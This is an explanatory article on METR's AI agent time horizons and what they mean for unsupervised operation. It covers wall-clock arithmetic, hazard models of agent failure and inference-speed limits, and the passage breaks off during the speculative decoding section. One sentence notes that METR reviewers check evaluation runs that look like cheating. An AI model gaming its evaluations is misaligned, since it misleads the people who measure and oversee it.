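# The speed of AI agents and what human-time task horizons imply for unsupervised operation

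## What a task horizon measures, and the clocks it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called a scaffold, that lets it act. The model alone only produces text. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a short word or part of one. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The scaffold gives the model some memory and tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs it in a loop. When the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the run reaches a limit on tokens or time.

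Since 2025, much of the debate about how capable these agents are has focused on the time horizon, a measure given in minutes or hours. It was introduced by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. A task's human task time is how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's time horizon is the human task time at which the agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The unit makes the figure easy to misread, because "27 hours" sounds like how long an agent runs.

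### How METR builds the figure

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples alone. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times as fast.

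METR then paid professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks while being timed. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. A task's human task time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, explained in episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that some people take many times longer than others, and the slowest would dominate an ordinary average. If nobody attempted or finished a task, METR used a researcher's estimate instead.

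Each agent attempts the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and METR converts each run's automatic score to a pass or a fail. The procedure ignores how long the agent takes, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

The last step is a curve. For each agent METR fits

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human task time and $p$ the predicted chance of success. The fit supplies the other two numbers. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same formula is easier to use as odds: the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $(h/t)^{\beta}$.

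In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in early 2026, at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. A slope of about 0.6 reproduces both figures. For a task that takes a person four hours, the odds of success are $(12/4)^{0.6}$, or about 1.9 to 1, which is a 66% chance. For a 24-hour task, the chance is still about 40%. The model therefore fails many tasks well below its 50% horizon and completes some well above it.

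Extending the formula to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure can't be trusted. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, warned in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring horizons at that level would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. The curve is also sensitive to results on the easiest tasks. A few failures on trivial tasks had flattened the whole curve for Opus 4.6. When METR's analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, a strict improvement, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

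Even when an agent's success rate averages 50% at a given task length, its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives such an agent a two-hour task usually won't know which group the task belongs to.

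### Current values and their error bars

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and the company's o3, from 2025, reached 110 minutes. The latest values come from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year, while the original paper found a doubling about every seven months. The 27 hours are working hours, so they equal a little over three eight-hour days for a person.

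Individual estimates are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra of METR explained that the task set had few very long tasks and that the model could already do nearly all the tasks in it. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set, so the November figure required new tasks.

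Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so many of the human times for these tasks are estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The November set seems to rely on estimates even more. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report, repeats METR's caveat that the human times in that set are mostly estimates. METR's March note found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. This noise probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, and so inflates the highest horizons. The note's tentative correction would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though its author could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

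A November 2026 reanalysis of the human times points partly the other way. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, included the uncertainty in those times when calculating the horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's averages leave out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, putting the current top value anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, so for now the growth rate is more certain than any model's horizon. The trend could still be off if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which only METR has the data to check.

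Task length also depends on who does the work. The people METR timed came to each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. On a small set of real changes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "27-hour task" may therefore take someone who knows the project only an afternoon. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. Kwa's January note puts those for visual computer use, such as clicking through a graphical interface, at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

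Human task time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Four clocks

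METR's measurements page describes the task horizon as "a measure of the difficulty of a task", not "the length of time that current AI agents can act autonomously". METR does not publish how long agents take, because that varies greatly with the company serving the model and with the setup. It says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kwa's January note defines a time horizon more exactly, as "the amount of serial human labor they can replace" at a 50% success rate, where "they" means AIs. Serial work has steps that must be done in order, so adding workers does not shorten it. By this definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complicated system does count as a long task, because each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to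 someone who remembers the earlier ones. The horizon is therefore relevant to autonomy, since the agents in METR's tests work without help and a long horizon is evidence that they can complete a long chain of dependent steps. It does not measure how long the agents take to complete them.

An invented example shows how much the various times can differ. Suppose a task would take a skilled engineer eight hours, including two hours waiting for a test job to run. The engineer decides to give it to an agent, spends ten minutes writing instructions and starts the agent at 9:00. The agent reads and edits code for 40 minutes, then launches the same two-hour job. At 11:40 it needs permission to open a database. The request takes only five minutes to handle, but the engineer is in a meeting and doesn't finish handling it until 13:10. The agent finishes at 13:30, and the engineer spends 15 minutes checking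 the result.

| Clock | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human task time | The time a skilled person would need for the task | 8 hours |
| Agent's working time | The time the agent spends on the work, waits excluded | 1 hour |
| Wall-clock time | Everything from start to finish, waits included | 4½ hours |
| Active human time | The time a person spends directing, checking or correcting the agent | 30 minutes |

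The gap between the second and third clocks is the time the agent spends on external waits, when it cannot proceed until a compute job finishes, a person responds or a physical process ends. A time horizon refers only to the first clock. Two agents with the same horizon could differ widely on the other three, and the same agent's times could vary from day to day depending on whether the engineer had a meeting.

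METR's own testing has the same gap. According to its measurements page, the agents could in theory finish their share of an evaluation, around 1,000 runs, in about one day. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people must review the runs that look like cheating.

Researchers have recently begun to measure active human time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active human time to speed up a program that trains a model. The Fable 5 group took roughly 4.4 active hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result. This comparison measures how much people achieved with their own working time. The agents' working time and the total wall-clock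 time are separate quantities.

Wall-clock time matters most to someone deciding how long an agent may go unchecked, particularly the length of each unattended run, in which the agent works and no person intervenes. In the example, the first such run lasted about four hours and contained 40 minutes of work. An agent several times faster than a person could finish a task that takes a person 27 hours within one working day, so a supervisor who takes a 27-hour horizon to mean that nothing big can happen before tomorrow may check far too late. It is no safer to assume that the agent will stay on track for 27 hours, because the horizon describes success half the time on well-specified software tasks and doesn't measure how an agent's behavior changes as it keeps running.

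## The arithmetic of converting human hours into clock hours

Converting human task time into clock time requires two more numbers. The speed ratio, $s$, is human working time divided by the agent's working time on the same work, with waits excluded from both. The waiting share, $q$, is the fraction of human task time spent on external waits that the agent cannot shorten, such as a test job that runs for two hours whether a person or an agent launches it.

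### From task time to wall-clock time

Take a task with a human task time of $H$ hours. A person would spend $qH$ of those hours waiting, and the agent has to wait just as long. The other $(1-q)H$ hours are work, which the agent gets through $s$ times as fast. Adding the two parts gives the wall-clock time:

$$T = H\left[q + \frac{1-q}{s}\right]$$

The overall speedup is the human task time divided by this:

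$$\frac{H}{T} = \frac{1}{q + (1-q)/s}$$

However fast the agent becomes, the $q$ in the denominator remains, so the speedup can never exceed $1/q$.

The top horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported was 27 hours. Suppose an agent works ten times as fast as a person, a round number used here because METR says only "several times faster". With no waits, the agent finishes a 27-hour task in 2.7 hours. If a fifth of the human time is waiting, the agent waits for 5.4 hours and works for about 2.2, so the task takes about 7.6 hours and the speedup drops from 10 to 3.6. Even an agent that worked instantly would need the 5.4 hours, which caps the speedup at 5.

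The table gives the wall-clock hours for the same 27-hour task at other speeds and waiting shares.

| Speed ratio | No waits | 5% waiting | 20% waiting | 50% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| Instant work | 0 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 13.5 |

The agent spends more time waiting than working once $s$ exceeds $(1-q)/q$, which is 4 when a fifth of the task is waiting. Beyond that, faster models save less and less time. For the agent with a speed ratio of 10, doubling the speed would save about an hour on the 27-hour task, while halving the waits would save 2.7 hours.

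Computer designers know the ceiling as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who was responding to people who expected large gains from connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed in production were for managing data. That work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve this overhead but was very unlikely to cut it to a third, which would leave 13 to 20% of the original load. He put the resulting limit at five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. The formula that now carries his name came later.

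Amdahl's argument assumes a fixed problem size. In a comment printed with the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel noted that larger problems can shrink the sequential share until it hardly matters. This can happen with agents too. If a project needs only one two-hour test, waiting takes 25% of the total time when there are six hours of coding, but about 3% when there are sixty. If the agent has to rerun the test after every few hours' worth of changes, the share doesn't shrink as the project grows.

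A single speed ratio also hides variation within a task. Suppose an agent does half of the work 30 times as fast as a person and the other half 3 times as fast. The average of the two ratios is 16.5, but the agent is only about 5.5 times as fast overall, because the slow half takes most of its time.

The formula leaves out waits that only the agent faces. In the engineer's invented example, $q$ was 0.25 (two hours out of eight) and $s$ was 6, so the formula gives a wall-clock time of three hours. The agent took four and a half hours because it also had to wait for database access, which a person might already have had. Anyone estimating $T$ for a real agent has to add such waits to the formula's result.

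### Work done between checks

"Days of autonomy" can mean how long a run lasts, how much work it contains, or how long an agent can go before it has probably failed. These can differ widely. If someone starts an agent at 17:00 on Friday and next checks it at 9:00 on Monday, the unattended run lasted 64 hours, even if the agent spent all but the first ten minutes waiting for a password. With no waits and a speed ratio of 10, the same run would contain 640 human hours of work, or sixteen 40-hour weeks.

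If nothing makes the agent wait, it does $s \times L$ human hours of work between two human checks $L$ hours apart, where $s$ is its speed ratio. A supervisor who leaves at 17:00 and returns at 9:00 leaves a gap of 16 hours. At a speed ratio of 10, the agent does 160 human hours of work in that gap, which gives the supervisor four weeks of one person's work to review. To review the work in portions of one eight-hour working day, the supervisor would need to check every 48 minutes.

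Waits reduce the amount considerably. If they take up a fifth of the task time, the agent completes 16 × 3.6, or about 57, hours of human task time overnight, and 11 of those hours are waiting. No increase in the agent's speed could raise the total above 80 hours. Slow test jobs and unanswered requests therefore limit how much can happen between checks, though they are rarely intended to.

### The half-life model

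The remaining question is how long an agent can go before it has probably failed. METR's curve gives the chance of success on a task of a given length, but it doesn't explain why longer tasks fail more often. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a task consists of many small steps, each with the same independent chance of going wrong, and one failed step fails the whole task. The chance of success is then the product of the chances for all the steps, and it shrinks by the same factor with every extra hour of human task time. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of human time $t$ is

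$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. The agent's chance of failing in the next minute of work, given that it has not failed yet, never changes. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, this is called a constant hazard rate. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord gives the example of an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work. Even if Tuesday's work is no harder, the agent has only a 25% chance of completing both days' work.

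Ord drew this curve over the success rates of six agents in the original METR study and judged that it fitted roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He did not make a formal statistical comparison, but recommended that someone do so.

The model also converts the 50% horizon into horizons at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 27-hour 50% horizon would therefore reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person up to about 23 minutes. Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, assuming that horizons double every seven months. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag would be a little under two years.

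Ord measures the half-life in human time, so the speed ratio doesn't affect an agent's chance of completing a particular task. But a faster agent reaches its first failure sooner because it does more work per hour. Its half-life in clock time is $h/s$. At human speed, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of working for 27 hours without failing. At ten times human speed, it would have the same chance of working for 2.7 hours without failing, and at a hundred times, 16 minutes.

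An agent can keep working after it makes a mistake. If the example agent makes one 2.7 hours into a 16-hour night, doesn't notice, and still has things to do, it will have built 133 human hours of work on that mistake by morning.

Under this model, an agent is very unlikely to complete all the work in a run of several days. In 72 hours without waits, the agent does 720 human hours of work, which is 26.7 half-lives. The chance of getting through all of it is $2^{-26.7}$, or about one in a hundred million. This result depends heavily on the assumption of no waits. With a waiting share of one fifth, 72 hours would cover only 257 hours of human task time, and the chance would rise to about one in 740.

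### Tasks differ in how hard they are

Early measurements already suggested that success falls off more gradually than the half-life model predicts. Under that model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across their models, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon was about ten times shorter. A larger gap means a flatter curve, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones than a single half-life would predict.

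The people METR timed fit the model even less well. Ord noted that they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. He gave the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but his own rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success makes it 0.4%, so the discrepancy is larger than he thought. A constant half-life of an hour and a half would mean that people almost never finish a two-week project. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier failures, and pointed out that the data mix people of different ability, which by itself flattens the curve. People in the study also often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, according to METR's January note by Thomas Kwa.

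In a footnote, Ord raised the same possibility for tasks. Some may be easier per minute of human time than others, and each could have a constant hazard even if the average across tasks does not. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks differ in this way. Among tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third and always failed another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern throughout METR's data. When an AI model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. This would have happened in about 60% of cases if each attempt had been an independent draw at the average success rate for tasks of that length.

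Because of this split, a second attempt after a failure is less likely to succeed than the first attempt was. Assume that GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each task in the remaining, mixed third, which makes its average success rate 50%. After a failure, a second attempt at the same task succeeds only about one time in six, because the task probably belongs to the group that the agent always fails. If outcomes were independent, the second attempt would succeed half the time.

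Variation between tasks also makes long runs more likely to succeed, on average, than the half-life model implies. Let every task have its own constant hazard $\lambda$, so that its chance of success is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and let $\lambda$ vary across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$. Averaging over all the tasks gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-\lambda h}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + t/h}$$

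This is METR's curve with a slope of 1. For 720 human hours of work and a 27-hour horizon, it gives a 3.6% chance of success instead of one in a hundred million. The chance is higher because runs on hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly runs on easy ones, even though no agent in the calculation becomes more reliable as it works.

### Ord's change of mind, and a reply to it

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard. He explained why in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), which responds to a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one number, $k$, to the half-life formula:

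$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, this is Ord's original model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. Ord was persuaded by the finding that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, because a curve with an extra adjustable parameter always fits at least as well. The values clustered around 0.6 for agents and had barely changed as models improved, while the value for people was about 0.37.

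METR's curve fitted slightly better than Hamilton's. Leaving the fit aside, Ord still leaned towards the Weibull curve as more plausible, but he stressed that the data do not show which curve is right and that the choice can change the 99% horizon by a factor of twenty.

The difference is just as large for long runs. The next table applies all three curves to the example agent, which has a 27-hour horizon, works at ten times human speed and never waits. The Weibull column uses a $k$ of 0.6. The METR column uses a slope of 0.6, which is about the slope for Claude Opus 4.6. The slope for the newest models could differ.

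| Unattended run | Human hours of work | Half-life model | Weibull curve | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 2.7 | 93% | 84% | 80% |
| 2.7 hours | 27 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 160 | 1.6% | 13% | 26% |
| 72 hours | 720 | 1 in 100 million | 0.7% | 12% |

So the prediction of one success in a hundred million tries comes almost entirely from the shape of the curve. The 12% deserves little trust either. The longest tasks in METR's public data take a person about 30 hours, so 720 hours is 24 times beyond them, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer tasks should continue the pattern. On each curve, though, a 72-hour run of this kind would succeed half the time once the horizon reached 720 hours, which is nearly five doublings away, or about 17 months at the recent rate.

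In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, proved that a METR curve with a slope of 1 or less can always arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard, as in the calculation above. It can also arise from tasks whose hazard rises as the agent proceeds, provided the tasks differ enough from one another. The low values of $k$ therefore don't establish Ord's conclusion that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has been working on a task. In one of Zhao's examples, a falling, a constant and a steeply rising hazard all produce exactly the same curve, so no amount of extra data on single attempts could tell them apart.

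Repeated attempts can show, under some assumptions, whether the hazard is constant, falling or rising. If a task has a constant hazard, the chance of passing it in both of two attempts is $(e^{-\lambda t})^2$, which equals $e^{-\lambda(2t)}$, the chance of passing a task of the same kind but twice as long in a single attempt. Requiring two successes should therefore halve the horizon, and requiring four should divide it by four. A falling hazard would shorten the horizon by more than that, and a rising hazard by less. Zhao cites an estimate by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that requiring four successes out of four shortens the horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, on average across models, which suggests a rising hazard.

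Zhao's own analysis used METR's two public releases of results from individual runs. No AI model showed a clearly falling hazard in the main tests. All five leading models in the older release showed a rising hazard, as did nine of the ten in the newer release under the main method. But when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had actually timed people, none of the ten showed a rising hazard. Errors in the human times or a different mix of tasks might explain the difference.

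Zhao's method also relies on an assumption that METR's data cannot test. The data record whether a run passed but not when it went wrong, so estimating a hazard from them requires assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a ten-hour task. If that is wrong, the same results could mean that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than its human task time. An experiment that stopped the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each, could distinguish between these explanations.

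For someone deciding how long to leave an agent alone, a check that finds good work is a reason to expect more of it, whether or not the hazard rises within each task. On METR's curve, a run that is still sound after 16 hours has nearly a 50% chance of still being sound after 72, because the task is probably one that suits the agent. Under the half-life model, the chance would be less than one in a million. A good result justifies expecting more good work only if the check can find errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 1,794 runs by coding agents, failures tended to begin early and show symptoms late.

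### Agents that correct their mistakes

Ord thought the good fit of his curve suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues at METR had already seen some improvement when they read transcripts of about 30 failed runs each from an early GPT-4 agent and a later agent. The early agent tended to repeat an action that had failed, while the later one was much better at adapting to a mistake.

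Recovery doesn't by itself contradict a constant hazard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* starts from the usual baseline, in which an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. It then describes a run as sound, contaminated by an error, or failed. In each step, a sound run picks up an error with probability $e$. A contaminated run recovers with probability $r$ or fails for good with probability $b$. The chance that an error turns out to be fatal is $b/(b+r)$, so as long as errors are rare, the run fails at a rate of about

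$$e \times \frac{b}{b+r}$$

per step. If the agent makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, its half-life rises from about 69 steps to about 690. The hazard is still roughly constant after the first few steps, only ten times lower. METR's horizons already include the benefit of whatever mistakes the agents corrected during the tests, so it would be wrong to raise the estimates for long runs a second time on that account. Recovery would change the shape of the curve only if agents got better or worse at it as a run continued.

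One experiment suggests that some agents' hazard rates rise as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten AI models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B, a fairly small open model, succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, it succeeded on 22%, compared with the 33% expected under a constant hazard. The paper attributes such shortfalls to persistent errors, because an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it. Persistence alone would not explain them, because if the overall error rate stayed the same, clustered errors would leave more runs error-free and raise success on long tasks. A shortfall like Qwen3's requires errors to become more frequent, or harder to repair, as tasks get longer.

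The other results in the same experiment look less bad for long runs. Average success across the ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to about 51% on long ones, then rose slightly on the longest. Squaring the short-task average twice would give 34% for the long tasks. Averaging strong and weak models flattens the curve, as does mixing easy and hard tasks, but the three best models still succeeded on at least 79% of the longest tasks. Finding out whether agents deteriorate over several days of continuous running requires direct tests, because a task four times as long as a short one can still be over in minutes.

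### One long task or many short ones

The discussion so far has treated the 720 human hours in a 72-hour run as a single task in which every part depends on the rest. But much of the work that people might leave an agent to do over a weekend is a queue of separate jobs, such as small bug reports. METR counts such a queue, like the thousand one-hour mathematics problems, as a short task done many times.

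When jobs are unrelated, a failure in one does not spoil the next. Suppose the example agent spends its 72 hours on 720 unrelated one-hour jobs. The half-life model gives a 97.5% chance of success on each, so the agent should complete about 702 and fail 18. The chance of completing every one is still one in a hundred million, but unrelated jobs don't all have to succeed. METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 88% per job, or about 632 successes and 88 failures. The half-life model is therefore more optimistic than METR's curve for a queue of short jobs, although it is more pessimistic for a single long task.

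A real 720-hour project probably lies between a queue and an unbroken chain. It would take one person more than four months, including time normally spent talking to colleagues and getting corrections from a manager. In METR's January note, Kwa pointed out that the organisation's tasks contain no such exchanges. It is therefore unclear whether an agent with a horizon of months or years could do a long project without feedback, or only with the feedback a person usually gets. An agent doing the same project in 72 hours would need a manager's weekly comments about every four hours, including at night.

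## Measurements of how fast models read, think and write

An agent's speed ratio depends partly on how quickly its model handles text, which is easier to measure than how quickly the agent finishes a task. Models think and write at the same speed but read hundreds of times faster, so their overall speed is not obvious from any one published figure.

### One step of an agent's work

In each turn of an agent's loop, the model reads whatever text is new, thinks, and writes a command, which the scaffold then runs. The time for one such step is

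$$t = d + \frac{n_{\text{read}}}{v_{\text{read}}} + \frac{n_{\text{think}} + n_{\text{write}}}{v_{\text{write}}} + t_{\text{tool}}$$

where $d$ is a fixed delay for the network and for queueing, each $n$ is a number of tokens, each $v$ is a speed in tokens per second, and $t_{\text{tool}}$ is how long the command runs. Thinking and writing share a speed because a model thinks by writing. It produces reasoning tokens, text in which it works through the problem before it answers.

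The table adds up one invented step, first at an ordinary writing speed of 100 tokens per second and then at ten times that.

| Part of the step | Ordinary writing speed | Ten times the writing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Reading 5,000 new tokens | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Thinking, 600 tokens | 6.0 s | 0.6 s |
| Writing a command, 200 tokens | 2.0 s | 0.2 s |
| Running the command | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
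| Total | 14.1 s | 6.9 s |

A hundred such steps would take 23½ minutes at the ordinary speed and 11½ minutes at the higher one. Writing ten times faster only halves the total time because the rest of each step takes as long as before (Amdahl's law). If a person would also have to wait five seconds for the command to run, that time counts as an external wait and doesn't affect the speed ratio.

Models read quickly because all the tokens of a prompt already exist, so the chips can process them in parallel. The research group Epoch AI measured reading speed by sending OpenAI and Anthropic models prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, with reasoning switched off, and timing how long each took to return the first token of a one-word answer. Every additional 10,000 tokens added 0.13 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.22 seconds for Claude Opus 5, which means they read roughly 78,000 and 46,000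 tokens per second, respectively.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol processed text more slowly as prompts got longer. Adding 10,000 tokens took an extra 0.14 seconds when the prompt was 100,000 tokens long and 0.32 seconds when it was a million. Epoch AI attributes the difference to attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. If each token attends to all earlier tokens, the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. Anthropic's models seem to avoid most of that growth. By Epoch AI's fitted curves, Sol would take about 18 seconds to start answering an 850,000-token prompt, and Sonnet 5 would take between 11 and 12. An agent seldom has to wait this long at each step, because providers can store the results of processing earlier text and process only what is new.

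Thinking can take much longer. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures the time until a model's first answer token, including any thinking beforehand. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports 231.55 seconds, or nearly four minutes, for Anthropic's strongest generally available model at maximum effort. The model writes 103 tokens per second, so it could produce about 24,000 tokens of reasoning in that time. The fixed delay and the reading can account for only a small part of the wait. At low effort, Artificial Analysis measured waits of only 2.27 seconds for the earlier Fable 5.1 and 2.46 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

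### Why writing is slow

A model cannot write its tokens in parallel, because each one depends on those before it. For every new token, the chip also has to move the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out how this limits speed. In the simplest case, with one chip and a short prompt,

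$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $p$ the bytes each one occupies, $B$ the bytes the chip can read from memory per second, $C$ the operations it can do per second, and $b$ the number of requests it handles together, called the batch size. The first term is the time to read the weights and the second is the time for the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the longer one sets the pace.

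Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 8 billion weights of two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes and does about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so it takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so if the chip served a single user, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Batching reduces this idle time by using one reading of the weights to produce a token for each of many users. Up to a batch of about 300, every user still gets around 200 tokens per second, and the cost per token falls in proportion to the batch size.

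Real savings are smaller than perfect sharing would give. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), a paper on the cost of running models, cites measurements in which increasing simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. Perfect sharing would have cut it by a factor of six.

A provider can increase the speed for each user by spreading the model's weights over several chips, so that each chip has less to read. But the chips must combine their partial results about four times in each of the model's layers, and each exchange takes several microseconds. For Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, Erdil's simplified formula gives a maximum of 234 tokens per second, on 26 chips. At that speed, reading weights takes about 1.6 milliseconds per token and exchanging results takes 2.6 milliseconds. With 52 chips, the speed would drop to about 209 tokens per second.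 A company with more chips than the optimum can use the extra ones to run more copies of an agent, but adding them to a single copy won't make it faster.

The same reasoning explains why larger models tend to write more slowly. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large writes half as fast. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit the rule well. The shortest times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. The rule applies to models that use all their weights for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them, which makes them faster than their size suggests.

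Increasing memory bandwidth alone doesn't speed models up much, because it leaves the delays between chips unchanged. Erdil estimated that doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by 20% or less, and that each new generation of Nvidia chips had raised speed by about 25% at a given cost per token. Those gains are small next to time horizons that grow tenfold in a year. If these trends continue, agents will be able to do much longer tasks well before ordinary chips make each step much faster.

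Long texts make writing slower or more expensive too, which matters for agents because their text grows with every step. The model stores a record of each earlier token and reads all these records to write the next one. Users in a batch share the reading of the weights, but each has separate records. For Mistral Large 2, whose weights take up 244 gigabytes, a 100,000-token text adds 36 gigabytes of records per user. With more than about seven such users in the batch, the records take longer to read than the weights. Erdil put the cost of reading these records at about $6 per million tokens written. Newer designs shrink the records, to about a sixth of that size in DeepSeek-V3, and scaffolds can shorten the text. Epoch AI notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by default condenses its text before it reaches 272,000 tokens.

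### Getting around the limit

Speculative decoding gets more than one token from each reading of the large model's weights. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass, which is possible because the draft already exists. The large model accepts a drafted token if it gives that token at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to its own probability for the token divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and chooses a replacement for the rejected token. The rule for choosing the replacement ensures that the finished text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

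If each drafted token has an independent chance $a$ of acceptance and the small model drafts $k$ at a time, the average number of tokens per round is

$$\frac{1-a^{k}}{1-a}$$

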